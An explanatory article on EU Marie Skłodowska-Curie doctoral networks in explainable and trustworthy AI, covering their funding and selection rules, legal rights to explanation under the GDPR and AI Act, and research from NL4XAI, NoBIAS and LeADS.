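# Marie Skłodowska-Curie doctoral networks on explainable and trustworthy AI

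## How a doctoral network is chosen, paid for and run

The Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions (MSCA) are the European Union's programme for the training, mobility and careers of researchers. Since 1996 they have supported more than 150,000 people across all fields of research. Their largest scheme, doctoral networks, funds consortia of universities, companies and other organisations that each hire a cohort of doctoral candidates and train them together on a shared theme. Since 2019 several consortia have focused on artificial intelligence (AI), particularly on building systems that can explain their outputs, treat people fairly, comply with the law or reflect human values. NL4XAI, one of the first, had eleven doctoral projects on AI that explains itself in everyday language.

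Until 2020 these grants were called Innovative Training Networks (ITNs), and their doctoral candidates were called "early-stage researchers" (ESRs). The money now comes from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. In *MSCA Doctoral Networks*, Ricketts (2026) puts the MSCA's share at 6.6 billion of the programme's 95.5 billion euros. The European Research Executive Agency (REA), where Ricketts is a project officer, runs the calls for proposals and manages the grants.

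### Members, candidates and contracts

A network needs at least three independent organisations, each in a different country. These countries must be EU member states or associated with Horizon Europe, and at least one must be a member state. Most networks are larger. The European Commission's *Guide for Applicants* (2026) distinguishes beneficiaries from associated partners. Beneficiaries receive grant money and must each recruit at least one candidate. Associated partners train candidates or host them temporarily but claim nothing directly from the grant, and they can be anywhere in the world. An organisation that only hosts visits must be an associated partner, so a company can have a large role in a network without receiving any EU money from it. Beneficiaries in any one country may together receive no more than 40% of the budget.

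Each candidate enrols in a university's doctoral programme and has an individual project, which the proposal must link to the others. The network adds training around the thesis. Candidates attend joint workshops and courses, including some on general skills such as intellectual property or communication, and many spend time on secondment at another organisation. Under the 2026 rules, a secondment can take up to half of a candidate's contract. A supervisory board oversees the network, and each candidate draws up a career development plan with the supervisor. Descriptions of the scheme present joint supervision by two organisations as common practice, but CORDIS's *MSCA Doctoral Networks 2026* makes it compulsory only for the industrial and joint doctorates described below.

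The Technical University of Munich's *Doctoral Candidate (MSCA) in Ethics and Societal Value Mapping for LLMs* (2024), for example, advertised a place in alignAI, a network on aligning large language models with human values. The candidate would enrol and work in Munich, where they would interview people and run a large survey on how language models affect vulnerable groups. They would also go on secondment to a technical university in the Netherlands and a research institute in Switzerland.

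Under the mobility rule, a candidate must not have lived or carried out their main activity in the recruiting organisation's country for more than 12 of the 36 months before the contract starts. Someone who has just finished a two-year master's degree in Munich therefore cannot take the Munich post but could take one in Eindhoven. Refugees are exempt from this rule. Nationality is mostly irrelevant, though the rules exclude people established in Russia and Belarus, among others.

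A standard network lasts at most 48 months and its contracts at most 36, so it has about a year to recruit if every candidate is to have the full term. A fourth year of thesis work has to be funded from another source. The grant covers at most 540 person-months, enough for fifteen candidates for 36 months each.

Two variants change these terms. In an industrial doctorate, every candidate spends at least half of their time outside academia and has supervisors from both inside and outside it. In a joint doctorate, several universities admit and supervise the candidate together and award a joint, double or multiple degree. Contracts can then last up to 48 months and the network up to 60. Both variants remain rare, with five industrial and eight joint networks among the 141 selected in the 2025 call.

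COFUND is a separate MSCA scheme that also pays for doctorates. It covers part of the cost of an organisation's own doctoral or postdoctoral programme, whereas a network grant reimburses eligible beneficiaries in full, at fixed rates, for a programme that the consortium has designed for the purpose. HAIF is a COFUND programme in AI. COFUND is also much smaller than the doctoral networks scheme. *Marie Kurier* (2026), the newsletter of NKS MSC, Germany's national contact point for the MSCA, lists 105.46 million euros for COFUND in 2026 and 593.03 million for doctoral networks.

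### The budget and the pay

The EU pays a network a fixed amount for every month that a candidate works and does not ask for receipts for each course or flight. Anyone can therefore calculate the core of a budget from the monthly rates. At the 2026 rates, the calculation for a full-size network is as follows.

| Contribution | Per month | One candidate, 36 months | Fifteen candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
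| Living allowance | €4,250 | €153,000 | €2,295,000 |
| Mobility allowance | €710 | €25,560 | €383,400 |
| Research, training and networking | €1,600 | €57,600 | €864,000 |
| Management and indirect costs | €1,200 | €43,200 | €648,000 |
| Total | €7,760 | €279,360 | €4,190,400 |

Almost two thirds of the money goes on employing the candidates. The research line, 57,600 euros over three years, has to cover conferences, courses, publication fees, secondment travel and research expenses, which leaves little for computing time. Candidates who want to train large models presumably depend on computers their hosts already own.

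The real figure differs from 4,190,400 euros mainly because the EU multiplies the living allowance by the recruiting country's cost-of-living coefficient and adds 660 euros a month for each candidate with a spouse, registered partner or dependent children. Long-term leave and special needs add smaller amounts.

Actual awards are in the same range. The European Commission's *MSCA awards €617.18 million for doctoral programmes* reports that the 2025 call selected 141 networks, which works out to an average of about 4.38 million euros each. The living allowance in that call was lower, at 4,010 euros a month according to a factsheet from the UK Research Office (UKRO, 2023), so the same calculation for fifteen candidates gives 4,060,800 euros. The average award was about 316,000 euros higher, and country coefficients and family allowances could plausibly account for the difference.

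The Commission's forecasts of how many candidates the networks will train deserve less weight than they usually get, because they appear to be the number of networks multiplied by the maximum of fifteen candidates each, not a count of planned posts. The Commission expected the 2025 networks to train "around 2 115" candidates, which is exactly 141 times fifteen. Its forecast for 2026 is 1,950 candidates in over 130 networks, and 1,950 is 130 times fifteen.

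The living allowance has to cover the employer's social security contributions as well as the candidate's own contributions and income tax, so the monthly rates are not salaries. In Germany, according to NKS MSC (2026), the living, mobility and family allowances together form the employer's gross cost, and all deductions come out of that sum. The alignAI advertisement, from October 2024, offered 3,342 euros gross a month, before tax and social security, plus a mobility allowance. It predates the 2025 and 2026 calls, so subtracting its figure from 4,250 euros does not give the employer's share. It is also unclear from the wording whether the university's own contributions had already been deducted. Either way, take-home pay was lower than 3,342 euros before the mobility allowance. With rare exceptions, candidates get an employment contract with full social security, including pension rights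 and sick pay, whereas a scholarship alone might offer neither.

### How proposals win

The European Commission's *Doctoral Networks 2026 call opens for submission* (2026) describes the scheme as open to all domains of research, "chosen freely by the applicants", and no part of the ordinary budget is set aside for trustworthy AI or any other topic. A consortium writes up to 30 pages on its research, training and organisation, and submits them to one of eight panels, such as Information Science and Engineering, Mathematics, or Social Sciences and Humanities. Since 2026, the first subject keyword applicants pick has determined the panel, which they previously named themselves. A network that mixes computer science with law may therefore compete with engineers or with social scientists, depending on that keyword.

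Outside experts score each proposal out of five on three criteria. In the European Commission's draft work programme for 2026–2027, excellence counts for 50% of the total, impact for 30% and the quality of implementation for 20%. A proposal needs at least 3 on every criterion and 70% overall, so scoring 3 on all of them (60%) is not enough. A proposal with 4.5 for excellence and 4 for the other two reaches 85% but might still not be funded, because each panel funds its ranked list from the top until its money runs out. The panels share the budget in proportion to the number of eligible proposals they receive. A surge of AI proposals would therefore bring more money to the panels that receive them, but would not make any single AI proposal more likely to be funded.

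A consortium that scored below 80% in the 2025 call could not submit a similar proposal in 2026. If 70% or more of the recruiting organisations are the same in both proposals, experts check whether the new one is a resubmission, whatever the applicants declare.

Most proposals are not funded. For the 2024 call, the European Commission's *MSCA awards €608.6 million for doctoral programmes* reports that 149 networks were selected from 1,417 applications, a success rate it gives as 10.6% (the division gives 10.5%). In 2025, applications rose to 1,616 and the number of networks selected fell to 141, a success rate of 8.7%. The 2026 call had a budget of €593 million and closed on 24 November. Applicants should receive results in April 2027, and the first projects should start that September. Engineering and information technology together accounted for 37.5% of the networks selected in 2025, but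 that category is far wider than AI, let alone trustworthy AI.

The 2026 call included one budget labelled for AI, a pilot called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). Its 30 million euros come from another part of Horizon Europe and are enough for about seven full-size networks. Applicants opt in within their ordinary proposal and explain how it fits RAISE. The REA takes the best-scoring proposals that missed ordinary funding, up to a total request of about three times the RAISE budget, and experts rank them on their original score and their relevance to RAISE.

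That relevance is mainly about AI for science and has little to do with trust. Ricketts says RAISE is for researchers who apply AI in their own science or develop new AI tools and methods, with the aim of training people in "AI-driven scientific methods across all disciplines". A chemistry network that uses machine learning to search for catalysts fits easily, but a network on discrimination in automated hiring fits only if it can present its work as a method for science. An explainability network might manage that, since scientists also want to know why a model predicts what it does, but it would compete on its usefulness to research and get no separate credit for fairness or legal compliance.

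### Explainable AI and trustworthy AI

Explainable and trustworthy AI overlap only partly, though these networks' titles constantly pair the two terms. Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods that show people why an AI system gave a particular output. These methods are needed because a system that learns from examples stores what it has learned as numbers, often millions or billions of them, and nobody can read the reason for a refused loan from those. One remedy is to use a model simple enough to follow, such as a short decision tree. Another is to keep the complex model and explain it from outside. A method can score how much each input, such as income or age, pushed the result up or down, look for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, or train a surrogate model, which is a simple, readable model that imitates the complex one.

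Explanations from outside can be wrong. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the original on 95 of 100 loan applications. For the other five, it explains decisions the original did not make, and even where the two agree, they may have reached the decision in different ways. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches what the system computed. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without being faithful, and may then be worse than none because people will believe it.

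Trustworthy AI is a policy term. In 2019 an expert group that the Commission had appointed published ethics guidelines that define it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and spell this out in seven requirements. People must stay in control of the system, which has to be safe and reliable, protect personal data, be transparent, treat different groups fairly, and benefit society and the environment. Someone must also answer for what it does.

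Explainability is one part of transparency, the fourth of the seven requirements, along with keeping records of how a system was built and telling people that they are dealing with a machine. A perfectly explained system can still discriminate, and a network on bias or data protection can work on trustworthy AI without producing any explanation methods.

### The right to an explanation

Impact makes up 30% of a proposal's score, and under this criterion explainability networks argue that Europeans have a legal right to an explanation when a machine makes a decision about them. They usually cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. Lawyers have disagreed about whether it contains such a right almost from the start.

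Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, a person can in most cases demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result, but the article does not mention explanations. The phrase about obtaining an explanation of the decision appears in recital 71, and recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law without creating rights of their own. Articles 13 to 15 do require organisations to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that this means a general description of how a system works, not the reasons for one person's result. Others read the same articles together and found a right to an explanation in them. The Court of Justice of the EU took a position closer to the second view in February 2025, in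 a case about a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, ruling that the person concerned can require an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. But that right covers automated decisions of the kind in Article 22, and how much human involvement takes a decision outside that article is still disputed.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions from the deployer, meaning the organisation that used the system. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services; systems for critical infrastructure are excepted. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects,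 and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated.

The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It does not have to explain the model's inner workings, so a bank or an employer might comply without any of the methods that XAI researchers develop. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the GDPR may therefore limit the article's practical effect. Sapienza and Palmirani (2026) argue in *Explainability, Standardisation, and the AI Act* that the information a system's maker gives the deployer often does not give the affected person a meaningful understanding.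 This problem seems to justify the networks' research better than the article does, because a deployer cannot explain a system it does not understand.

The right in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed the central rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. However, those rules are in Chapter III, and the postponement does not mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86.

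It is difficult to see whom the AI Act's right to an explanation binds yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Under the amended transitional clause, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. On that wording, the right has little practical force before 2 December 2027, and from then on it applies first to new and substantially redesigned systems. Makers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

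## NL4XAI and its eleven doctoral projects

NL4XAI began in 2016, when José María Alonso-Moral of the University of Santiago de Compostela made a research visit to Ehud Reiter and Kees van Deemter at the University of Aberdeen. Reiter and van Deemter were specialists in natural language generation, the branch of AI that turns data into text. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had just launched its programme on explainable AI. In *The NL4XAI program*, a 2026 retrospective, Alonso-Moral recalls that a talk in Aberdeen about Marie Curie training networks suggested a way to combine the two fields. He discussed a plan with Reiter, van Deemter and other researchers at a conference in 2018, and the EU approved their proposal in 2019.

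The network took its motto from Reiter's remark that people prefer to explain things in words, with pictures as a complement. Most explanation methods of the time produced scores or charts, which suit a data scientist better than a patient or a loan applicant. In its project description on CORDIS, the network promised AI that non-experts could use, and promised to test every development on people. It also claimed that EU law gives people a general right to an explanation, though the law doesn't clearly grant one.

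### The consortium and its four strands

Alonso-Moral counts twenty institutions, ten of them beneficiaries. Santiago hosted two of the eleven projects, and the other nine beneficiaries hosted one each. The Spanish technology firm Indra was the only company among the beneficiaries. Other companies, including Orange, Accenture and the clothing group Inditex, took part as partners. Eleven full contracts would cost about 3.07 million euros at the 2026 rates, before country and family adjustments. The actual grant was presumably smaller, because the EU has since raised the living allowance.

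One of the four research strands was about building explainable models. The other three, meant to support it, were about generating language, using argumentation (the formal study of how reasons support or attack a claim) and designing interactive interfaces. According to TU Delft's *Learning to design robust natural language generation models for explainable AI* (2022), the network had held four joint training events for its doctoral candidates by April 2022, on subjects including law and ethics.

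The table shows where the projects stood when Alonso-Moral wrote the retrospective.

| Project | Host | First candidate left? | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining black-box models | Santiago de Compostela | No | Mariotti, 2024 |
| From grey-box to explainable models | Santiago de Compostela | Yes | Babakov, 2025 |
| Explaining probabilistic reasoning | Aberdeen | Yes | Sivaprasad, expected 2026 |
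| Explaining logical formulas | Utrecht | Yes | Calò, 2026 |
| Linking language to images | Malta | No | Cafagna, 2024 |
| Explainable models for text production | CNRS, Lorraine | No | Faille, 2023 |
| Argumentation-based recommender system | IIIA-CSIC, Spain | Yes | Lefebre Lobaina, expected 2026 |
| Interactive argumentation schemes | Warsaw University of Technology | Yes | None |
| Explanations by virtual characters | Twente | No | Srivastava, expected 2026 |
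| Interactions to mitigate human biases | Delft | No | Rieger, 2024 |
| Explainability in process mining | Indra | No | Nannini, 2024 |

### Does a surrogate reason like the original?

Researchers usually test a surrogate model by how often its predictions match the original model's, but this doesn't show whether the two models reached those predictions in the same way. Two of the candidates, Mariotti and Sivaprasad, worked with Alonso-Moral on a stricter test called shapGAP, which compares the two models' SHAP values as a stand-in for their reasoning (*Beyond Prediction Similarity*, 2023).

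SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs that led to it, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model gives the average loan applicant a 50% chance of repaying. For one applicant, the estimate is 70% based on income alone, 60% based on debts alone and 90% based on both. Income adds 20 points if it is considered first and 30 if it is considered second, an average of 25. Debts add 10 or 20 points, an average of 15. The two shares add up to 40 points, the difference between 50% and 90%.

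With $M$ inputs, the SHAP value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when it knows only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is what input $i$ adds to a particular set, and the fraction weights the sets so that every order of arrival counts equally. The number of sets doubles with each extra input. Twenty inputs already make more than a million combinations, so software usually approximates the result.

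shapGAP calculates these values for the original and the surrogate on the same cases and measures how far apart they are. With ordinary straight-line distance, the average gap over $N$ cases is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left\lVert \phi^{\text{original}}(x_n)-\phi^{\text{surrogate}}(x_n)\right\rVert_2$$

Suppose both models start from a baseline score of 0 and give an applicant a score of 1. The original attributes 0.6 to income, 0.3 to debts and 0.1 to age, while the surrogate attributes 0.1 to income, 0.3 to debts and 0.6 to age. The predictions are identical, but the gap between the attributions is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0^2+0.5^2}$, or about 0.71. Anyone who relied on the surrogate would tell the applicant that age mattered most, although it had little effect on the original model's score.

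A gap of 0.71 cannot be judged large or small on its own, because doubling every score would double the gap. The measure is most useful for choosing between surrogates of the same model. Mariotti and colleagues tested it alongside the traditional measures on healthcare and finance data, and concluded that a model can be accurate at its task and still give unfaithful explanations.

Explanations had been compared in this way before shapGAP. An overview of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German research centre for AI, describes work from 2019 that checked whether two models had the same most important inputs. Uptake of shapGAP also looks modest, as the University of Aberdeen's record of the paper lists seven Scopus citations. But the underlying problem is still current. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) applies a related check to surrogates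 of computer simulations. It measures how well the SHAP rankings agree, because a surrogate can be accurate without reflecting the simulator's mechanics.

shapGAP's main weakness is that it inherits SHAP's faults. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that repeated runs can give substantially different explanations for the same person and the same trained model. Some of the gap between a surrogate and its original could therefore be noise. A sensible control would be to run SHAP twice on the original and measure the gap between the two runs. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, object more fundamentally that SHAP scores as currently defined can mislead the people who rely on them. They propose a new definition rather than abandoning Shapley values altogether. shapGAP could presumably adopt better scores if researchers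 agreed on them, but for now a small gap shows only that two SHAP explanations are similar, and both could be wrong.

### Putting a chain of evidence into words

SHAP shows which inputs mattered, but not how one piece of evidence led to the next. Jaime Sevilla, the first candidate on the Aberdeen project, worked on explaining those steps in Bayesian networks. These models represent a situation as variables, such as diseases and symptoms, and the probabilities that connect them. When a user enters what is known, the network updates the probabilities of the other variables. The calculation is hard to follow because evidence can flow in either direction between causes and effects, and along several routes at once.

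*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) contains an early version of the method. Nikolay Babakov, a candidate in Santiago, continued developing it after Sevilla left. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) describes the later version, in which a "factor argument" is a route or group of routes from the observed facts to the variable in question. A program finds the routes, calculates how much each step shifts the odds and carries the shift forward to that variable. It then ranks the arguments by strength and uses fixed templates to put the strongest into words.

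In one of the paper's examples, an abnormal X-ray makes it more likely that a patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer. The patient does not have tuberculosis, so cancer becomes more likely. The program writes out both steps, with a word for the strength of each.

The difficult part is deciding which routes belong together. Suppose C is true only when A and B are both true, and A and B are independent coin flips. C starts with odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A is true multiplies those odds by three, and so does learning that B is true. If the program treated these as separate arguments, it would multiply the odds by nine and put the probability of C at 75%, even though C is certain once both are true. The program therefore compares the combined effect of the routes with the product of their separate effects, and presents the routes as a single argument when the difference exceeds a threshold.

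Sevilla and colleagues tested the arguments against a standard algorithm for calculating probabilities, on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables, with 200 random trials on each. The two sets of probabilities were closely correlated (at least 0.92), but the average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, and the arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. This suggests an explanation would usually point in the right direction while overstating the certainty. The templates might add to the problem, because they use "strongly" for any shift in log-odds between 1 and 10, and a shift of 1 (assuming natural logarithms) takes a probability from 50% only to about 73%. The method also slows quickly as networks grow, and its designers recommend it for networks of around 20 variables.

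They then tested the explanations on 25 computing specialists, discarding the answers of four who had misunderstood the task or rushed it. Each participant saw two scenarios from the lung disease network, explained in three ways: a bare statement of how the probability had changed, an earlier method that sorts evidence into supporting and non-supporting, and factor arguments. All three came with pictures of the network. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand the update, giving factor arguments 4.1 out of 5, the bare statement 3.24 and the earlier method 3.15. Factor arguments also received 27 of the 41 votes for the most helpful explanation.

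This is decent evidence that people with a technical background like the method, but weak evidence that it would help a doctor. None of the participants took part as a clinician, and the method was tested on a small demonstration network. The participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could predict what the network would do next. Most voted twice, so the 41 votes carry less statistical weight than votes from 41 different people would. Some participants found the explanations too detailed, and most found the pictures very helpful, which fits Reiter's view that visualisation should accompany words.

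### Fluent explanations from language models

Templates guarantee that every sentence corresponds to a step in the calculation, but they produce stiff prose. When NL4XAI started, more fluent text generators were prone to obvious errors. The network ran a spring school on the problem in Nancy in April 2022, with speakers from Google and Orange. TU Delft warned in its announcement that generated text might leave out information from its input, or add content that was irrelevant or contradicted the input.

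Large language models have since made fluent explanations easy to produce. *Explainability in Context* (2025) assigns them the role of turning technical explanations into accessible language for the public, which is close to what NL4XAI set out to do. Checking whether an explanation is true is now the hard part. If a language model rewrites a list of SHAP values, a reader can at least compare the text with the list. When a model explains its own answer, the explanation is more text from the same model, and its faithfulness is much harder to check because there is no such list to compare it with.

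Researchers can look for evidence inside a model, but the companies behind many of the most widely used models do not give outsiders that access. Researchers can instead study an open model as a surrogate for a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this approach on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It compared the models' predictions and how those predictions changed when parts of the input were removed one at a time. It found that matching predictions substantially overstated how similarly the models behaved. Mariotti and colleagues had warned of the same mistake with far smaller models.

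SHAP also has limits as a way to explain language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 of a model's internal features with the effects of altering those features directly. The scores were moderately good at identifying which features mattered, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in the two set-ups, but they did not reliably show the direction in which a feature pushed the output. If an explanation gets the direction wrong, someone could conclude that their high income had counted against them when it had helped.

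Babakov's dissertation points to a more cautious use of language models, in which they help build a Bayesian network that people can inspect, and the network then does the reasoning. According to CiTIUS's notice of the December 2025 defence, *Novel Methods for Bayesian Networks Construction and Explanation using Natural Language*, Babakov built a benchmark to measure how well language models construct these networks and tried the approach in a case study with real users. A language model might still propose a false causal link, but an expert could see and remove it.

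### Warning people about their own bias

Alisa Rieger's project in Delft was part of the interfaces strand, and its best-documented result concerns how users reason. People who search the web on a debated topic tend to favour results that confirm what they already think. In *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) tested whether a search page could counteract this with a nudge, a design that steers people without removing any of their options.

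Participants with a clear opinion on a topic such as school uniforms or vegetarianism saw twelve search results, half on each side. Some pages hid four results behind a warning about confirmation bias, and participants had to click a button to reveal them. The hidden results either agreed with the participant or were chosen at random. A second study added pages that showed the warning without hiding any results. The table gives the average share of participants' clicks that went to results they agreed with.

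| Search page | First study (282 people) | Second study (307 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58% | 53% |
| Agreeing results labelled and hidden | 34% | 34% |
| Agreeing results labelled only | not tested | 41% |
| Random results labelled and hidden | 55% | 56% |

Hiding search results and adding a warning label clearly changed what people clicked on, and the second study found the same effect with new search results. But more than half of the participants who had hidden results in the second study never revealed any, and people avoided hidden results even when these had been chosen at random. They may have been saving effort. Rieger and colleagues concluded that hiding results risks manipulating people, while a label alone encourages them to choose for themselves.

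The evidence against hiding results is stronger than the evidence for labelling them. If labels make people think, they should reduce clicks on results that feed the bias but not on results labelled at random. The averages fit this pattern, but the planned test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.02, above the threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set because they were testing ten hypotheses. They also found no evidence that any version of the page affected how far people changed their minds. They excluded everyone who clicked on nothing or spent less than a minute on the results, so the findings apply only to people who made some effort to search.

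### What the network completed

Five candidates resigned and the network replaced them, so sixteen people held the eleven posts. Seven projects had produced a doctorate by the time of Alonso-Moral's retrospective. Three more theses, at Aberdeen, IIIA-CSIC and Twente, were still pending, and the Warsaw project will not produce one.

Resignations seem to account for much of the delay. Five of the six projects that kept their first candidate had led to a doctorate, compared with two of the five that had to replace theirs. A replacement who arrives midway through a four-year grant has little chance of finishing a thesis before it ends, even with a full 36-month contract. Babakov and Calò both finished after the network had closed. The network overran its planned four years and held its final conference in May 2024. Alonso-Moral also mentions the pandemic and Brexit-related requirements as difficulties.

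The retrospective counts 58 publications: 36 conference papers, 11 journal articles, 4 book chapters and the 7 dissertations. The network also released nine datasets, including one that describes images at several levels of abstraction. According to CiTIUS's *Opening the AI Black Box*, Mariotti's dissertation included applications at Inditex intended to make key processes more efficient and transparent.

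The network probably did not deliver the common software it promised. According to the original project description, the main results would go into a single open-source framework for explainable AI, accessible to all European citizens. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers work up to September 2021, repeated the promise and added that the network would validate its systems against the EU expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI. Alonso-Moral's retrospective mentions neither the framework nor the checklist. It directs readers to an online archive of the network's outputs, and Sevilla and colleagues published the code for factor arguments separately. Other researchers can reuse these outputs, but they would be of little use to a citizen trying to understand an automated decision.

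## Networks on bias, law, robots and language models

NL4XAI's candidates worked on different parts of the problem of explaining AI in everyday language. Other Marie Skłodowska-Curie networks have studied discrimination, data law, robots and language models, and several recruit lawyers or social scientists alongside computer scientists. NoBIAS combined disciplines in one team, alignAI pairs candidates from different fields, and LeADS tried to train each candidate in both law and data science.

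| Network | Coordinator | Dates or call | Candidates | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoBIAS | L3S, Leibniz University Hannover | From January 2020 | 15 | Bias in data, algorithms and results |
| LeADS | Sant'Anna School, Pisa | From 2021 | 15 | Four conflicts over data |
| TRAIL | University of Hamburg | March 2023 to February 2027 | 10 in the EU's report | Robots' behaviour and decisions |
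| alignAI | Technical University of Munich | 2024 to 2028 | 17 | Three uses of language models, plus shared themes |
| TUAI | Silesian University of Technology | October 2024 to September 2028 | 13 | Four areas of machine learning |
| HAIF | University of Turku | 2023 COFUND call | 25 | Four faculties of one university |
| JustHealth | University of Macerata | 2024 call | 8 | Two diseases or symptoms |
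| TTRAIL | University of Rennes | 2025 call | 15 | Stages of radiotherapy |

### Following bias through a system

A hiring system can discriminate because its data record past discrimination, because of how its algorithm learns from the data, or because of how an employer uses its scores. NoBIAS divided its doctoral projects among these three stages. According to the University of Southampton's *NoBIAS*, the consortium had eight organisations in five countries and ten associated partners from outside academia, including banks and healthcare organisations.

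CORDIS's report on the network's first two years names five candidates working on data, four on algorithms and six on results. Going by its descriptions, one candidate in each group did legal or social research, and the other twelve did technical work. In the data group, Miriam Fahimi did long ethnographic fieldwork while the other four developed and tested technical methods. In the algorithms group, Ioanna Papageorgiou studied whether the law allows organisations to process personal data to remove bias. In the results group, Alejandra Bringas Colmenarejo worked on a legal framework for rights to information and explanation, while the others studied explanation methods and how bias changes over time. Bias can appear even after a model is finished, for example when someone picks the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or no.

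Papageorgiou's question matters because many methods for correcting bias need the very data that the law restricts. Reweighing, an established method that predates NoBIAS, is a simple example. Suppose an employer has records of 100 applicants, and hired 36 of the 60 from group A (60%) but only 12 of the 40 from group B (30%). Reweighing gives each record the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

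where $g$ is the applicant's group and $y$ is the decision. The top of the fraction is how common that combination would be if group and decision were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually was.

| Past applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, hired | 36 | 0.80 | 28.8 |
| Group A, rejected | 24 | 1.30 | 31.2 |
| Group B, hired | 12 | 1.60 | 19.2 |
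| Group B, rejected | 28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

After weighting, both groups have a hiring rate of 48%, and the employer can train a model on the weighted records. The employer needs to know each past applicant's group to calculate the weights, but the finished model can be used without recording a new applicant's group. Deleting race from the records would not have the same effect, because a postcode or a school can serve as a proxy for race.

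NoBIAS's best-known legal result concerns when racial information can be collected. In CORDIS's *Fairness awareness training helps researchers reduce AI bias*, project manager Gourab Kumar Patro says one candidate found this was possible if the stated purpose was only to mitigate bias in the algorithm, not to select anyone.

That is too simple as a general rule. The GDPR prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless one of its listed exceptions applies, and correcting bias is not one of them. An employer could ask for explicit consent, but applicants may not feel free to refuse. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data (including synthetic data) would not be enough. They must also restrict access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Patro's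 account is therefore broadly consistent with the AI Act, but an organisation could not rely on a good purpose alone to make the processing lawful.

The candidates had published seven papers by December 2021. Wolfgang Nejdl, the coordinator, told CORDIS that computer scientists had tried to reduce bias through technical changes to their models, and that the question now was whether those changes complied with the law.

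### Training lawyers and data scientists together

LeADS centred its training on that kind of question. CORDIS's *Bridging the gap between data science and law* describes the project's goal as creating a new profession, the "legality attentive data scientist", who would keep new technology within the law and help to prevent laws that no technology could satisfy. The programme included six interdisciplinary modules.

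The network organised its research around four "crossroads", areas where legal and technical interests meet or conflict. CORDIS's *Legality Attentive Data Scientists* shows how it distributed the fifteen candidates:

- **Privacy versus intellectual property** (three candidates). A person may want to see data that a company regards as a trade secret.
- **Trust in data processing** (four candidates). This group's topics included the line between unfair commercial practices and discrimination.
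- **Data ownership** (three candidates). One question was whether personal data can be treated as something like property.
- **Empowering individuals** (five candidates). Topics included moving data from one service to another.

Each candidate also co-wrote one of six working papers, in twos or threes. Five papers had candidates from different crossroads. For example, a candidate from the privacy group and one from the ownership group worked together on one paper about trade secrets and personal data.

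Robert Lee Poe and Soumia Zohra El Mestari wrote the LeADS paper closest to NoBIAS's subject, an analysis of automated hiring presented at a leading conference on algorithmic fairness in 2024. Its title refers to a conflict between algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination, which can arise even though fairness methods are meant to prevent discrimination. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and group B does worse. The employer could equalise the interview rates by lowering group B's cut-off to 62. An applicant from group B who scores 65 would then get an interview, but one from group A with the same score would not, and could complain of direct discrimination. EU law permits some positive action, but the Court of Justice has ruled against automatic and unconditional preference for one sex in hiring. Reweighing is probably less exposed to this complaint because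 the finished model can apply one standard to everyone, although its designer chose the weights by group.

It is harder to judge whether LeADS created its new profession. Some candidates clearly worked in both law and data science. Maciej Zuziak published a technical paper on federated learning, which trains a shared model while the data stay with their owners, and also wrote about it as a way to manage personal data. Others seem to have stayed closer to one discipline, and many of the joint papers look like ordinary collaboration between specialists. That may be enough for most purposes, since a company can employ a lawyer and a data scientist, but it is a more modest result than fifteen people who are expert in both fields.

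Much of LeADS's output also has little to do with AI. It includes publications on digital identity, consent to DNA testing and the effect of the GDPR on competition between social media companies, as well as a board game for discussion. LeADS belongs among the trustworthy AI networks mainly because AI systems depend on data, and its research on who may use those data is relevant whether or not the models are explainable.

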